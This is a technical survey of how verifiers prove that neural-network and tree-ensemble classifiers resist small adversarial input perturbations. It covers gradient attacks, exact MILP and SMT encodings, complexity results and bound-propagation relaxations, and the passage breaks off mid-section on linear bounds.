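# Local robustness verification of neural networks and tree ensembles against adversarial inputs

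## Small input changes, the models, and what a verifier must prove

Local robustness verification is the task of proving that no small change to a given input can alter a trained classifier's prediction. The classifier may be a neural network that labels photographs or an ensemble of decision trees that scores loan applications. A verifier is a program that searches for such a proof. The proof covers every point in the neighbourhood around the input, including points no tester would try, but it covers nothing outside that neighbourhood. A proof for one photograph of a dog therefore implies nothing about the next photograph.

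### Adversarial perturbations

The task became important after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. They took correctly classified images and used an optimiser to search for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, that would move each image into a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel within its legal range. The optimiser could only approximate the smallest change, but for every network and sample they studied, it produced an altered image that a person could hardly tell from the original. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, classified a whole column of altered photographs as "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues called such inputs adversarial examples, and the change that produces one is an adversarial perturbation.

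Random noise is far less harmful than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable to people, but the classifier still got 51% right. Sampling random points around an input is therefore a poor way to check whether its prediction is safe.

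Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to linearity. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have average size m, moving every input by ε in the direction that raises the score increases it by ε·m·n. With 3,072 inputs, weights averaging 0.1 in size and ε = 0.01, the score rises by about 3. Modern networks are built from pieces that behave almost linearly, so they should be vulnerable in the same way. To test this, Goodfellow et al. computed the gradient of the network's loss (the quantity that training minimises) with respect to the input, and shifted each pixel by ε according to the sign of its gradient. This fast gradient sign method takes one step and one gradient computation. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits.

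### The perturbation set

A proof about small input changes requires a precise definition of which changes are allowed. The set of allowed inputs is called the perturbation set. It is usually a ball around the original input x0, containing all points x with ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε for some norm ‖·‖ and radius ε.

Digital images normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which is divided by 255 before it reaches the classifier. A radius of ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm lets each colour value change by up to 8 levels, so a value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108. All the values may change at once and independently. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. With 17 whole-number choices for each, there are roughly 10^3,780 possible images that an ordinary file could store.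 The perturbation set also includes images with fractional values in between.

Four ways of measuring size recur in the literature. The table compares them on two changes to such an image.

| Norm | What it measures | All 3,072 values moved by 8/255 | One value moved from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any coordinate | 0.031 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length (root of the summed squares) | 1.74 | 1 |
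| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 96.4 | 1 |
| ℓ0 | number of coordinates changed | 3,072 | 1 |

An ℓ∞ limit allows a small change to every input value, whereas an ℓ0 limit (ℓ0 is not strictly a norm) allows changes of any size to a few values. Goodfellow and colleagues argued for starting with ℓ∞ because 8-bit images discard detail finer than 1/255 of their range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. The ℓ∞ ball is also convenient because it is an axis-aligned box, so each coordinate varies independently within its own interval. Most verification work uses it, though that does not show how well any such ball matches what real attackers do.

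### What the models compute

Each neuron in a ReLU network takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies ReLU(t) = max(t, 0). A neuron is active when its value before the ReLU is positive and inactive otherwise. The last layer omits the ReLU and produces one score, or logit, for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. As long as no neuron switches between active and inactive, the network is a linear function of the input. When a neuron switches, a different linear function applies, but the output still changes continuously.

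*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard decision tree, in which each internal node holds the index of one feature and a threshold. An input goes to the left child if that feature is at or below the threshold and to the right child otherwise, until it reaches a leaf, which holds a value. The inputs that reach a given leaf fill an axis-aligned region called the leaf box. For example, inputs that pass the tests "feature 1 at most 3" and "feature 2 above 5" lie in a rectangle that is unbounded on two sides. An ensemble sends the input through all its trees and adds up the leaf values. With two classes, the sign of the total determines the prediction.

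This description covers both common families of tree ensembles. A random forest trains its trees separately and combines their outputs by voting or averaging. Gradient boosting adds one tree at a time, each correcting the errors left by the earlier trees, as *ZKBoost* (2026) summarises for the widely used XGBoost library. The difference hardly matters for verification, since both trained models are sums over leaves. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) notes that the trees together divide the input space into finitely many boxes, a property that verifiers can exploit. The output is constant within each box and jumps at the borders, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

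### Margin, local robustness and the robust radius

Let y be the correct class and f_k(x) the score of class k at input x. The margin is

μ(x) = f_y(x) − (the highest f_k(x) among the other classes k ≠ y).

The model predicts y while the margin is positive. For a two-class tree ensemble, the summed leaf value serves as the margin, with its sign flipped if y is the negative class. A counterexample is a point in the perturbation set where the margin is zero or negative, since most of this literature counts ties as failures. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) state that the model is robust at x0 exactly when the minimum of the margin μ(x) over the perturbation set is positive. Almost every verifier works with this form of the property, which reduces a claim about infinitely many inputs to the sign of one number.

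Robustness can also be expressed as a distance. Chen and colleagues define the exact robust radius, r*, as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The input is robust at every radius below r*, and a counterexample exists at every radius above it. A verifier that can decide whether the input is robust at a given radius ε can also be used to find r* by binary search. Each answer halves the interval that contains r*, so ten answers narrow it about a thousandfold.

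### A small network to carry through

A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show most of what verifiers do. Its neurons compute

z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2, h1 = ReLU(z1), h2 = ReLU(z2),

and its margin is 2.5 − h1 − h2. One can picture two classes, where the correct one always scores 2.5 and its rival scores h1 + h2. The original input is (0, 0), where the margin is 2.5, and the perturbation set is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1, which is the square running from −1 to 1 in both coordinates. The values at its corners are as follows.

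| Corner (x1, x2) | z1 | z2 | h1 | h2 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| (−1, −1) | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

The smallest margin at a corner is 0.5, and for this network that is also the smallest margin anywhere in the square, so the network is robust at (0, 0) for radius 1. Each ReLU of a linear function is convex (its graph bends only upwards), and so is the sum h1 + h2. The margin is a constant minus that sum, so it is concave, and a concave function on a box takes its minimum at a corner. Troxell and colleagues use the same fact to build test cases whose right answer they know in advance. h1 and h2 each reach 2 somewhere in the square but never at the same point, because z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which cannot exceed 2.

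The same argument gives the exact radius r*. In a square of radius r, the worst corners are (r, r) and (r, −r), where h1 + h2 = 2r and the margin is 2.5 − 2r. The margin reaches zero at r* = 1.25.

Checking only the corners of the box does not work for realistic networks. Their later layers give some neurons positive weights and others negative ones, so the margin is no longer concave and its minimum can be anywhere in the box. Even when the margin is concave, a box in 3,072 dimensions has 2^3,072 corners, which is too many to check.

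### Searching for a counterexample

Before attempting a proof it makes sense to look for a counterexample, since finding one ends the matter. The standard search for neural networks is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack. It repeats the fast gradient sign step with a smaller step size α:

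1. Choose a random starting point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point.
3. Move every coordinate by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the perturbation set. For an ℓ∞ ball this means clipping: any coordinate more than ε from its original value returns to the nearest allowed value, and image attacks also clip to the legal pixel range.
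5. Return to the gradient computation, until the prediction changes or the steps run out. Then, if time permits, restart from another random point.

On the small network, raising the loss is equivalent to lowering the margin. Suppose the attack starts at (0.2, 0.5) with α = 0.5. Only the first neuron is active there, the margin is 1.8, and increasing either coordinate lowers the margin. The first step leads to (0.7, 1.0), where the margin is 0.8. The second would lead to (1.2, 1.5), but clipping moves the point to (1, 1), where the margin is 0.5. Further steps leave it there. This is the true minimum, but the attack's output doesn't show whether it found the minimum or got stuck elsewhere.

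An attack that starts at (−0.5, 0.2) does worse. Both neurons are inactive there, so the gradient is zero and the attack never moves from its starting point, where the margin is 2.5. Enlarging the radius to 1.5 doesn't help, although the square then contains the counterexample (1.5, 0), which has margin −0.5. The gradient is zero throughout a quarter of the square, and also at the original input under the usual convention that ReLU has slope 0 at 0. Random restarts are the remedy, since the chance that ten of them all land in that quarter is about one in a million. Nobody knows the corresponding probability for a real network.

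PGD does not work on tree ensembles because it follows the gradient, which is zero almost everywhere in these models. Some attacks on them only query the model's predictions, and *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) uses the tree structure by moving from leaf to leaf.

An attack that finds no adversarial example gives only limited evidence that none exists. Mądry and colleagues made the best case for trusting PGD. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers, which suggests that more restarts would have gained little. They also acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist where gradient-based search would not find them. Measured accuracy also drops as the attack takes more steps. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images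 correctly, but at a radius of 8 pixel levels its accuracy was 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven PGD steps and 45.8% after twenty.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, later identified two common causes of failure in PGD. Its fixed step size is often a bad one, and its usual loss function, cross-entropy, can become flat. If a network's scores are very large, the computed gradient rounds to zero and the attack stalls. Dividing all the scores by a constant makes the attack work again without changing any prediction. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradient without removing the weakness. Croce and Hein combined two improved versions of PGD with two other kinds of attack into AutoAttack, and ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but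 two cases, accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

AutoAttack can also miss counterexamples. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify ten planted points each while resisting attack everywhere else. They then searched around the planted points with AutoAttack and with PGD at 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, far more than a normal evaluation uses. In 206 of the 260 cases, the search found no counterexample, although one existed. In the two networks they examined more closely, the planted points lay on average less than a thousandth from the nearest correctly classified input, in perturbation sets of radius 0.5 and 0.2. They built these networks to make counterexamples hard to find, so the miss rate is weak evidence about ordinary networks. But the misses do show that an input isn't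 necessarily robust just because a strong attack failed.

### Bounds, verdicts, soundness and completeness

An attack gives an upper bound on the minimum margin, because the minimum cannot exceed the margin at any point the attack visits. A verifier computes a lower bound, a number that the margin provably does not fall below anywhere in the perturbation set, usually by replacing the model with something simpler that includes everything the model can do. Similarly, attacks bound the distance r* from above and verifiers bound it from below, as Chen and colleagues point out. On the small network, the counterexample at (1.5, 0) shows that r* is at most 1.5, and a proof at radius 1 shows that it is greater than 1.

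These bounds lead to three possible verdicts:

- Proved: the lower bound is positive, so no counterexample exists.
- Violated: the search has produced a point with a margin of zero or less.
- Unknown: the lower bound is not positive and no counterexample has turned up, or time has run out.

"Unknown" is not a mild form of "violated". The input may be perfectly robust and the lower bound merely too loose to show it.

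A verifier is sound if it never calls a non-robust input robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves robustness or finds a counterexample. The definition in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine. Running the model once on an alleged counterexample is enough to check this, whereas a proof of robustness can't be checked so quickly. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless. Completeness requires much more computation, because computing the exact minimum margin of a ReLU network is NP-hard, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026). With a time limit, even a complete verifier will return "unknown" on hard inputs.

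Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) set out the rules of the yearly competition for neural network verifiers in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each instance consists of a network, a property (for example one image and one radius) and a time limit. A correct "holds" or "violated" earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. The organisers seldom know the right answer beforehand, so when tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation must provide a valid counterexample.

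### Clean, attacked and certified accuracy

Three statistics summarize results on single inputs across a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attacked accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a particular attack. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved robust at the stated radius. Many papers call attacked accuracy "robust accuracy", a usage that *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces to Mądry and colleagues. That term is too strong, because an input that survives one attack may be misclassified under another. If the verifier is sound, the true share of correctly classified, robust inputs lies between certified and attacked accuracy.

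How wide that gap can be depends heavily on the network's training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports all three figures for two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture at ε = 8/255. The first was trained on PGD examples alone, and the second learned from the first with an extra training term that rewards provable bounds.

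| Network | Clean | Attacked (AutoAttack) | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PGD examples | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Trained for provable bounds as well | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

For the network trained with provable bounds, the true robust accuracy is known to within 0.85 percentage points, or 85 images in a test set of 10,000. For the other network, it could be almost anywhere up to 41.99%. That network is more accurate on clean images and may well be more robust too, but a leading verifier could prove almost nothing about its robustness. The "about 0%" figure comes from a small sample, the first ten images, and the verifier failed on all of them with 1,000 seconds for each. If it could verify a fifth of all images, it would still fail on ten in a row about one time in nine.

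## Exact verification of networks as a constraint problem

One way to prove robustness is to write down everything a counterexample would have to satisfy and then show that nothing satisfies it. For the small network at radius 1, a counterexample would be a choice of values meeting all of these constraints:

- the perturbation set: −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- the network: z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2, h1 = ReLU(z1), h2 = ReLU(z2)
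- the negated property: 2.5 − h1 − h2 ≤ 0

If a solver finds such values, (x1, x2) is a counterexample. If it shows that none exist, the constraints are unsatisfiable and the network is robust. A classifier with many classes needs a separate list of constraints for each rival class, or a single list that joins the negated properties with "or".

Every constraint here is linear except the two ReLU equations. Without them, the constraints would form a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. Exact verifiers differ mainly in how they handle the ReLUs.

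### Encoding a ReLU with a binary variable

A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some variables must take whole-number values. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used one binary variable a for each unstable neuron. If z is known to lie between l and u, with l < 0 < u, then h = ReLU(z) is equivalent to

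h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

Setting a = 0 turns the third inequality into h ≤ 0, so h is 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. Setting a = 1 turns the fourth into h ≤ z, so h equals z, and the first requires z ≥ 0. A stable neuron needs no binary variable, since h = z when l ≥ 0 and h = 0 when u ≤ 0.

On the small network, z1 and z2 both range from −2 to 2. The constraints for the first neuron are h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ z1, h1 ≤ 2·a1 and h1 ≤ z1 + 2(1 − a1), and those for the second have the same form. The two binary variables give four activation patterns, and the margin is linear in each.

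| a1, a2 | Inputs covered | Margin | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1, 0 | z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5, at (1, 1) |
| 0, 1 | z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 2.5 − x1 + x2 | 0.5, at (1, −1) |
| 1, 1 | z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2·x1 | 0.5, wherever x1 = 1 |

No pattern allows a margin of zero or less, so the network is robust. Unlike the corner check, this argument does not require the margin to be concave, and it works for ReLU networks of any depth. However, n unstable neurons can produce up to 2^n patterns.

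Solvers are designed to avoid visiting them all. They first let each a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. On the small network, this relaxation allows h1 to be as large as z1/2 + 1 and h2 as large as z2/2 + 1. Their sum is then at most x1 + 2, which can reach 3, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.5, which is inconclusive. The solver next fixes a1. With a1 = 0, the bound rises to 0.5, and that half of the problem is finished without fixing a2. With a1 = 1, the bound is still −0.5, so the solver has to fix a2 as well. It finishes after three cases instead of four, and the saving can be enormous when a network has hundreds of unstable neurons.

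Loose values of l and u leave the encoding correct but weaken its relaxation. With l = −10 and u = 10 for both z1 and z2, the first relaxation would give a lower bound of −8.5 instead of −0.5. Bounds that are too narrow are worse, because they make the verifier unsound. With u = 1, the encoding would exclude the corner (1, 1). The next section explains how verifiers obtain safe values of l and u.

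### Reluplex: repair first, split later

The other approach uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine logical case analysis with a specialised procedure for a theory such as linear arithmetic. An SMT solver can treat each ReLU as an either-or statement, but it may then have to check every combination, which is about 10^90 cases for 300 ReLUs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built Reluplex, a solver that delays splitting into these cases for as long as possible.

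Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. The values always satisfy the equations but may break some of the upper and lower bounds. It repeatedly picks a variable that is out of bounds and moves it back, adjusting others to keep the equations true. If no other variable has room to move, the constraints have no solution. Reluplex treats z and h as separate variables and lets them disagree for a while too:

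1. Use simplex steps to bring every variable within its bounds.
2. Look for a neuron where h differs from ReLU(z), and repair it by changing either h or z.
3. Return to the first step if the repair has pushed another variable out of bounds.
4. If the same neuron keeps breaking, split the problem into one case with z ≤ 0 and another with z ≥ 0.
5. Stop with a counterexample when every constraint holds, or with a proof when every case has ended in a contradiction.

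For the small network at radius 1.5, where counterexamples exist, suppose the solver starts with all values at 0. The negated property requires h1 + h2 ≥ 2.5, so the solver might raise h1 to 2.5. This disagrees with z1 = 0, so the solver sets z1 to 2.5, which x1 = 1.5 and x2 = 1 produce. Now z2 is 0.5 while h2 is still 0, so the solver raises h2 to 0.5. Every constraint then holds, and the solver has found the counterexample (1.5, 1), with margin −0.5, without splitting. At radius 1 no sequence of repairs can succeed, and the solver proves this by splitting. If z1 ≤ 0, then h1 is 0 and h2 would have to reach 2.5, above its maximum of 2. The case z1 ≥ 0 fails in the same way after a second split.

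Katz and colleagues split on a neuron only after five repairs. They also tightened the bounds on all variables during the search. After they had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the new bounds often fixed all the others as active or inactive. When a contradiction arose, the solver could use conflict analysis, a standard technique in SMT solvers, to undo several earlier splits at once.

### The ACAS Xu experiments

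Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had replaced a lookup table of more than 2 GB with 45 networks totaling less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and receives five numbers describing an encounter (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds). It scores five advisories ("clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

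The first experiment compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple queries, each known to have a solution, with a four-hour limit per query. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs, solved three within about a second and timed out on the other five, where, according to its logs, it could not avoid splitting. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

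The second experiment checked ten safety properties. One is that if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks and timed out on four. The 41 proofs took about 4.6 days of computing and 1.5 million splits. Another property, about a large vertical separation after a "weak left" advisory, was false. The counterexample confirmed earlier signs from simulations that the network disagreed with the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

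The third experiment tested local robustness, in the sense used here, on one network with five arbitrary inputs and five ℓ∞ radii from 0.01 to 0.1. Three inputs were robust at every radius, and the other two had counterexamples at 0.05 but not at 0.025. Larger radii took far longer to prove. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at radius 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that, because of rounding errors, its verdicts were not fully guaranteed to be sound.

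These networks have remained a standard test. The 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe used the ten properties in 186 instances and allowed 116 seconds for each, whereas the original runs had taken from seconds to days.

### Mixed-integer programming with tighter bounds

Gurobi performed poorly on ACAS Xu, but Tjeng and colleagues obtained much better results with mixed-integer programming by computing l and u more carefully. Their verifier first bounds each neuron with a fast method. If the neuron might still be unstable, it runs a slower, more precise method that solves linear programs. It computes the bounds for the perturbation set around the given image rather than for all possible images, and keeps l and u separate instead of replacing them with −M and M for a single large M.

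They measured the effect of each choice by removing it. On one MNIST network at ε = 0.1, the full verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average. Without the fast first pass, it took 7.8 seconds. Using bounds computed for all possible images raised the time to 58 seconds, not counting an hour of initial work. Using symmetric bounds raised it to 4,598 seconds, over a thousand times the full verifier's time. The encoding was exact in every version, so the differences came from the information the solver had before it started to branch. Tjeng and colleagues report that their verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the nearest counterexample for MNIST images, although they took Reluplex's times from another paper instead of running it themselves.

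The verifier settled every test image for that MNIST network. At ε = 0.1, 4.38% of the images were either misclassified or had a counterexample, and the rest were proved robust. No one had previously determined this figure exactly for an MNIST classifier under ℓ∞ perturbations of this size. PGD had found failures on 4.11% of the images, and the best earlier proof had shown only that the figure was at most 5.82%. PGD missed more failures at larger radii. On a network of the same design trained for ε = 0.4, it found failures on 39.22% of images, while the true figure was 48.98%.

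Total size was a poor predictor of difficulty. The table gives averages for four MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. "Classes ruled out" is the number of the nine wrong classes that the bounds alone could exclude.

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Classes ruled out | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained for provable bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Same architecture, trained on PGD examples | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.7 s |
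| Larger convolutional, trained for provable bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.3 s |
| One hidden layer, trained for a different kind of bound | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312.4 s |

The smallest network took the longest to verify. A neuron that is stable given the bounds l and u adds almost no work for the solver, but an unstable one may double the number of cases.

The largest network Tjeng and colleagues verified had 107,496 ReLUs, and the solver timed out on 0.31% of the CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 8/255. But the network's training had favoured provable bounds so heavily that it misclassified 72.93% of the unaltered images, and its certified accuracy was 22.4%. The result shows that exact methods can verify a large network if few of its neurons are unstable, which is rarely true of networks trained only for accuracy.

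### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. This means that a counterexample can be checked in polynomial time, and that a fast general method for finding one would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. The proof translates 3-SAT, another NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

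With 1 for true and 0 for false, small pieces of network called gadgets can do the logic:

- not(x) = 1 − x
- or(x1, x2, x3) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3), which is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 otherwise
- and: add up the outputs of all m clauses and require the total to be m

The construction must still force the network's inputs, which are real numbers, to be 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues added a gadget that computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a very small ε and required its output to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that this fails because every x between 0 and 1 satisfies the constraint. For example, if every input is 1/2, each clause adds up to 1.5 and its "or" gadget outputs 1, so every formula appears satisfiable. Their replacement gadget computes |x − 1/2| − 1/2, which two ReLUs can express and which is zero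 only at 0 and 1.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the easier half of the proof. Katz and colleagues had argued that one can guess a counterexample and run the network on it, but had not shown that a counterexample with reasonably few digits must exist. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the activation pattern. Once the pattern is fixed, a linear program finds the input, and standard theory limits how many digits that input needs. Their article expands an earlier version, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), and they do not dispute the theorem in either version.

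One of their constructions is a local robustness problem in all but name. It needs a single hidden layer, and for a formula with n variables it computes

S(x) = (sum of |xi − 1/2| over all variables) − (sum of ReLU(1 − the three terms) over all clauses).

When every input lies between 0 and 1, S is at most n/2, and it equals n/2 only when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. If the margin is n/2 − S(x), the classifier is robust within ℓ∞ radius 1/2 of the point where every input is 1/2 exactly when the formula has no solution.

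Proving robustness is the opposite question, whether the property holds for every input, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) describes it as coNP-complete. Unless NP equals coNP, some robust networks therefore have no short proof of their robustness. Ladner and colleagues' competition includes 100 networks that use the gadgets to encode random 3-SAT formulas whose answers are known in advance, which makes wrong verdicts easy to spot.

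### What worst-case hardness implies for trained networks

Assuming P ≠ NP, NP-completeness rules out a verifier that is exact and fast on every network. The hardness proof uses networks built to encode logical formulas, which people don't train networks to do, so it doesn't show how often hard cases arise in practice.

Random noise in a network's weights does not always make exact verification easy, so the hard cases do not all depend on delicate coincidences that the randomness of training would destroy. Soltanalian (2026) proved this in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* for networks with one hidden layer and weights between −1 and 1, adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight. Under a standard assumption, no exact verifier runs in polynomial expected time on the noisy versions of all such networks. The proof starts from formulas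 that are either satisfiable or leave at least a tenth of their clauses unsatisfied under every assignment. The network's maximum output differs between the two kinds of formula by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of clauses, and noise this small almost never closes that gap. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not show typical trained networks to be hard to verify.

Verification remains hard even when the network's shape is restricted. A ReLU network with d inputs and k hidden layers of at most n neurons has on the order of n^(k·d) linear pieces, which a verifier could check one by one. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that no algorithm can be substantially faster in the worst case, assuming that 3-SAT requires exponential time. It also proves that approximating a network's maximum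 output to within any constant factor is NP-hard.

In practice, verification can take far less work than such limits suggest. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six layers of about 50 neurons, for which the formula gives roughly 10^51 pieces, but Reluplex needed only 1.5 million splits to prove its most computationally demanding property on 41 networks. For a given trained network, the number of unstable neurons and the quality of the bounds predict solving time much better than the complexity class does.

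### Exact solvers in current tools

Few leading verifiers now run an exact solver on a whole network. The best tools in the 2026 competition rely on fast bounding methods that run on graphics processors, and split the problem only where the bounds are inconclusive. They still use exact solvers for particular tasks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks, after tightening l and u with its own methods. The runner-up, Vibecheck, also includes a mixed-integer solver, and Bright can pass subproblems to one. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, keeps the architecture of an SMT solver and uses Gurobi for its linear programs.

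Exact solvers are also useful for testing other verifiers. Troxell and colleagues use the mixed-integer encoding to compute r* for a network, the size of the smallest perturbation that makes another class score as high as the correct one. They then set ε just below r* to create an instance that is only barely robust.

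## Bounding a network's output layer by layer

Exact encodings need a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every neuron, and the fastest verifiers try to decide robustness using only such bounds. They replace the set of values that each layer can produce with a simpler set that contains it, called a relaxation. If the margin is positive everywhere in the relaxation, the network is robust. Otherwise the verdict is "unknown", so a verifier that relies only on relaxations is sound but incomplete.

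Relaxations differ mainly in how much they retain about the links between neurons. On the small network from the first section, the main types give these results:

| Relaxation | What it retains | Margin bound at radius 1 | Proves every radius below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | a range for each neuron | −1.5 | 0.625 |
| Zonotopes, linear bounds, triangles | each neuron's dependence on the input | −0.5 | 0.833 |
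| Semidefinite | products of pairs of values | 0.086 | 1.036 |
| Both neurons jointly | which pairs (h1, h2) can occur together | 0.5 (exact) | 1.25 (exact) |

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, keeps one interval per neuron. If z is a weighted sum of earlier outputs h_j plus a constant b, and each h_j lies between l_j and u_j, then z is at least

b + (sum of w_j·l_j over the positive weights) + (sum of w_j·u_j over the negative weights).

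Swapping l_j and u_j gives the upper bound. ReLU is nondecreasing, so applying it to both ends of the interval for z gives the interval for h. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

On the small network at radius 1, z1 and z2 both range from −2 to 2, so h1 and h2 both range from 0 to 2. The margin is then at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. Each interval is exact, but this bound is loose because h1 and h2 are never both 2. At radius r the bound is 2.5 − 4r, which reaches zero at r = 0.625, half the true robust radius.

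IBP bounds are usually too loose for networks trained in the ordinary way. IBP is still widely used as a training loss, including by Melis and colleagues, because training can push the weights towards values that keep the intervals narrow.

### Zonotopes and star sets

A zonotope describes every value as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared noise symbols, each of which varies between −1 and 1. On the small network at radius 1, x1 and x2 can serve as the noise symbols. This keeps the exact relation between z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, so the possible pairs (z1, z2) form the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2 instead of the square that IBP uses.

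Weighted sums turn one zonotope into another without any loss, but a ReLU on an unstable neuron does not. The usual remedy encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l) and adds a new noise symbol for the gap between them. For z1 this gives

h1 = z1/2 + 1/2 + e1/2, with e1 between −1 and 1.

The expression for h2 has the same form, with its own symbol e2. The two expressions add up to x1 + 1 + (e1 + e2)/2, which is at most 3, so the margin is at least −0.5. This bound is tighter than the interval bound because x2 cancels in the sum. However, the method has to store, for every neuron, a coefficient for each input and for each unstable neuron before it.

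A star set also describes values as a centre plus weighted variables, but it can constrain those variables with any list of linear inequalities, not just separate ranges. An unstable neuron adds one variable h and three inequalities: h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and an upper line. Computing a bound then requires solving a linear program, which is slower than adding up coefficients. A verifier can instead cut the star in two where z = 0 and continue with both pieces. This adds no approximation error, but the number of pieces may double at every unstable neuron. NNV and nnenum, two entrants in the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, are based on star sets.

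### Linear bounds propagated backward

The most widely used method keeps two linear functions for each neuron, one below its output and one above. For an unstable neuron, the best upper line passes through the ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u):

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

ReLU is convex, so its graph lies on or below this chord. From below, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 will do:

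h ≥ α·z, with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

α·z is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. The upper line can't be varied in the same way, because any other valid line is looser at one or both ends.

The verifier then works from the margin back to the input:

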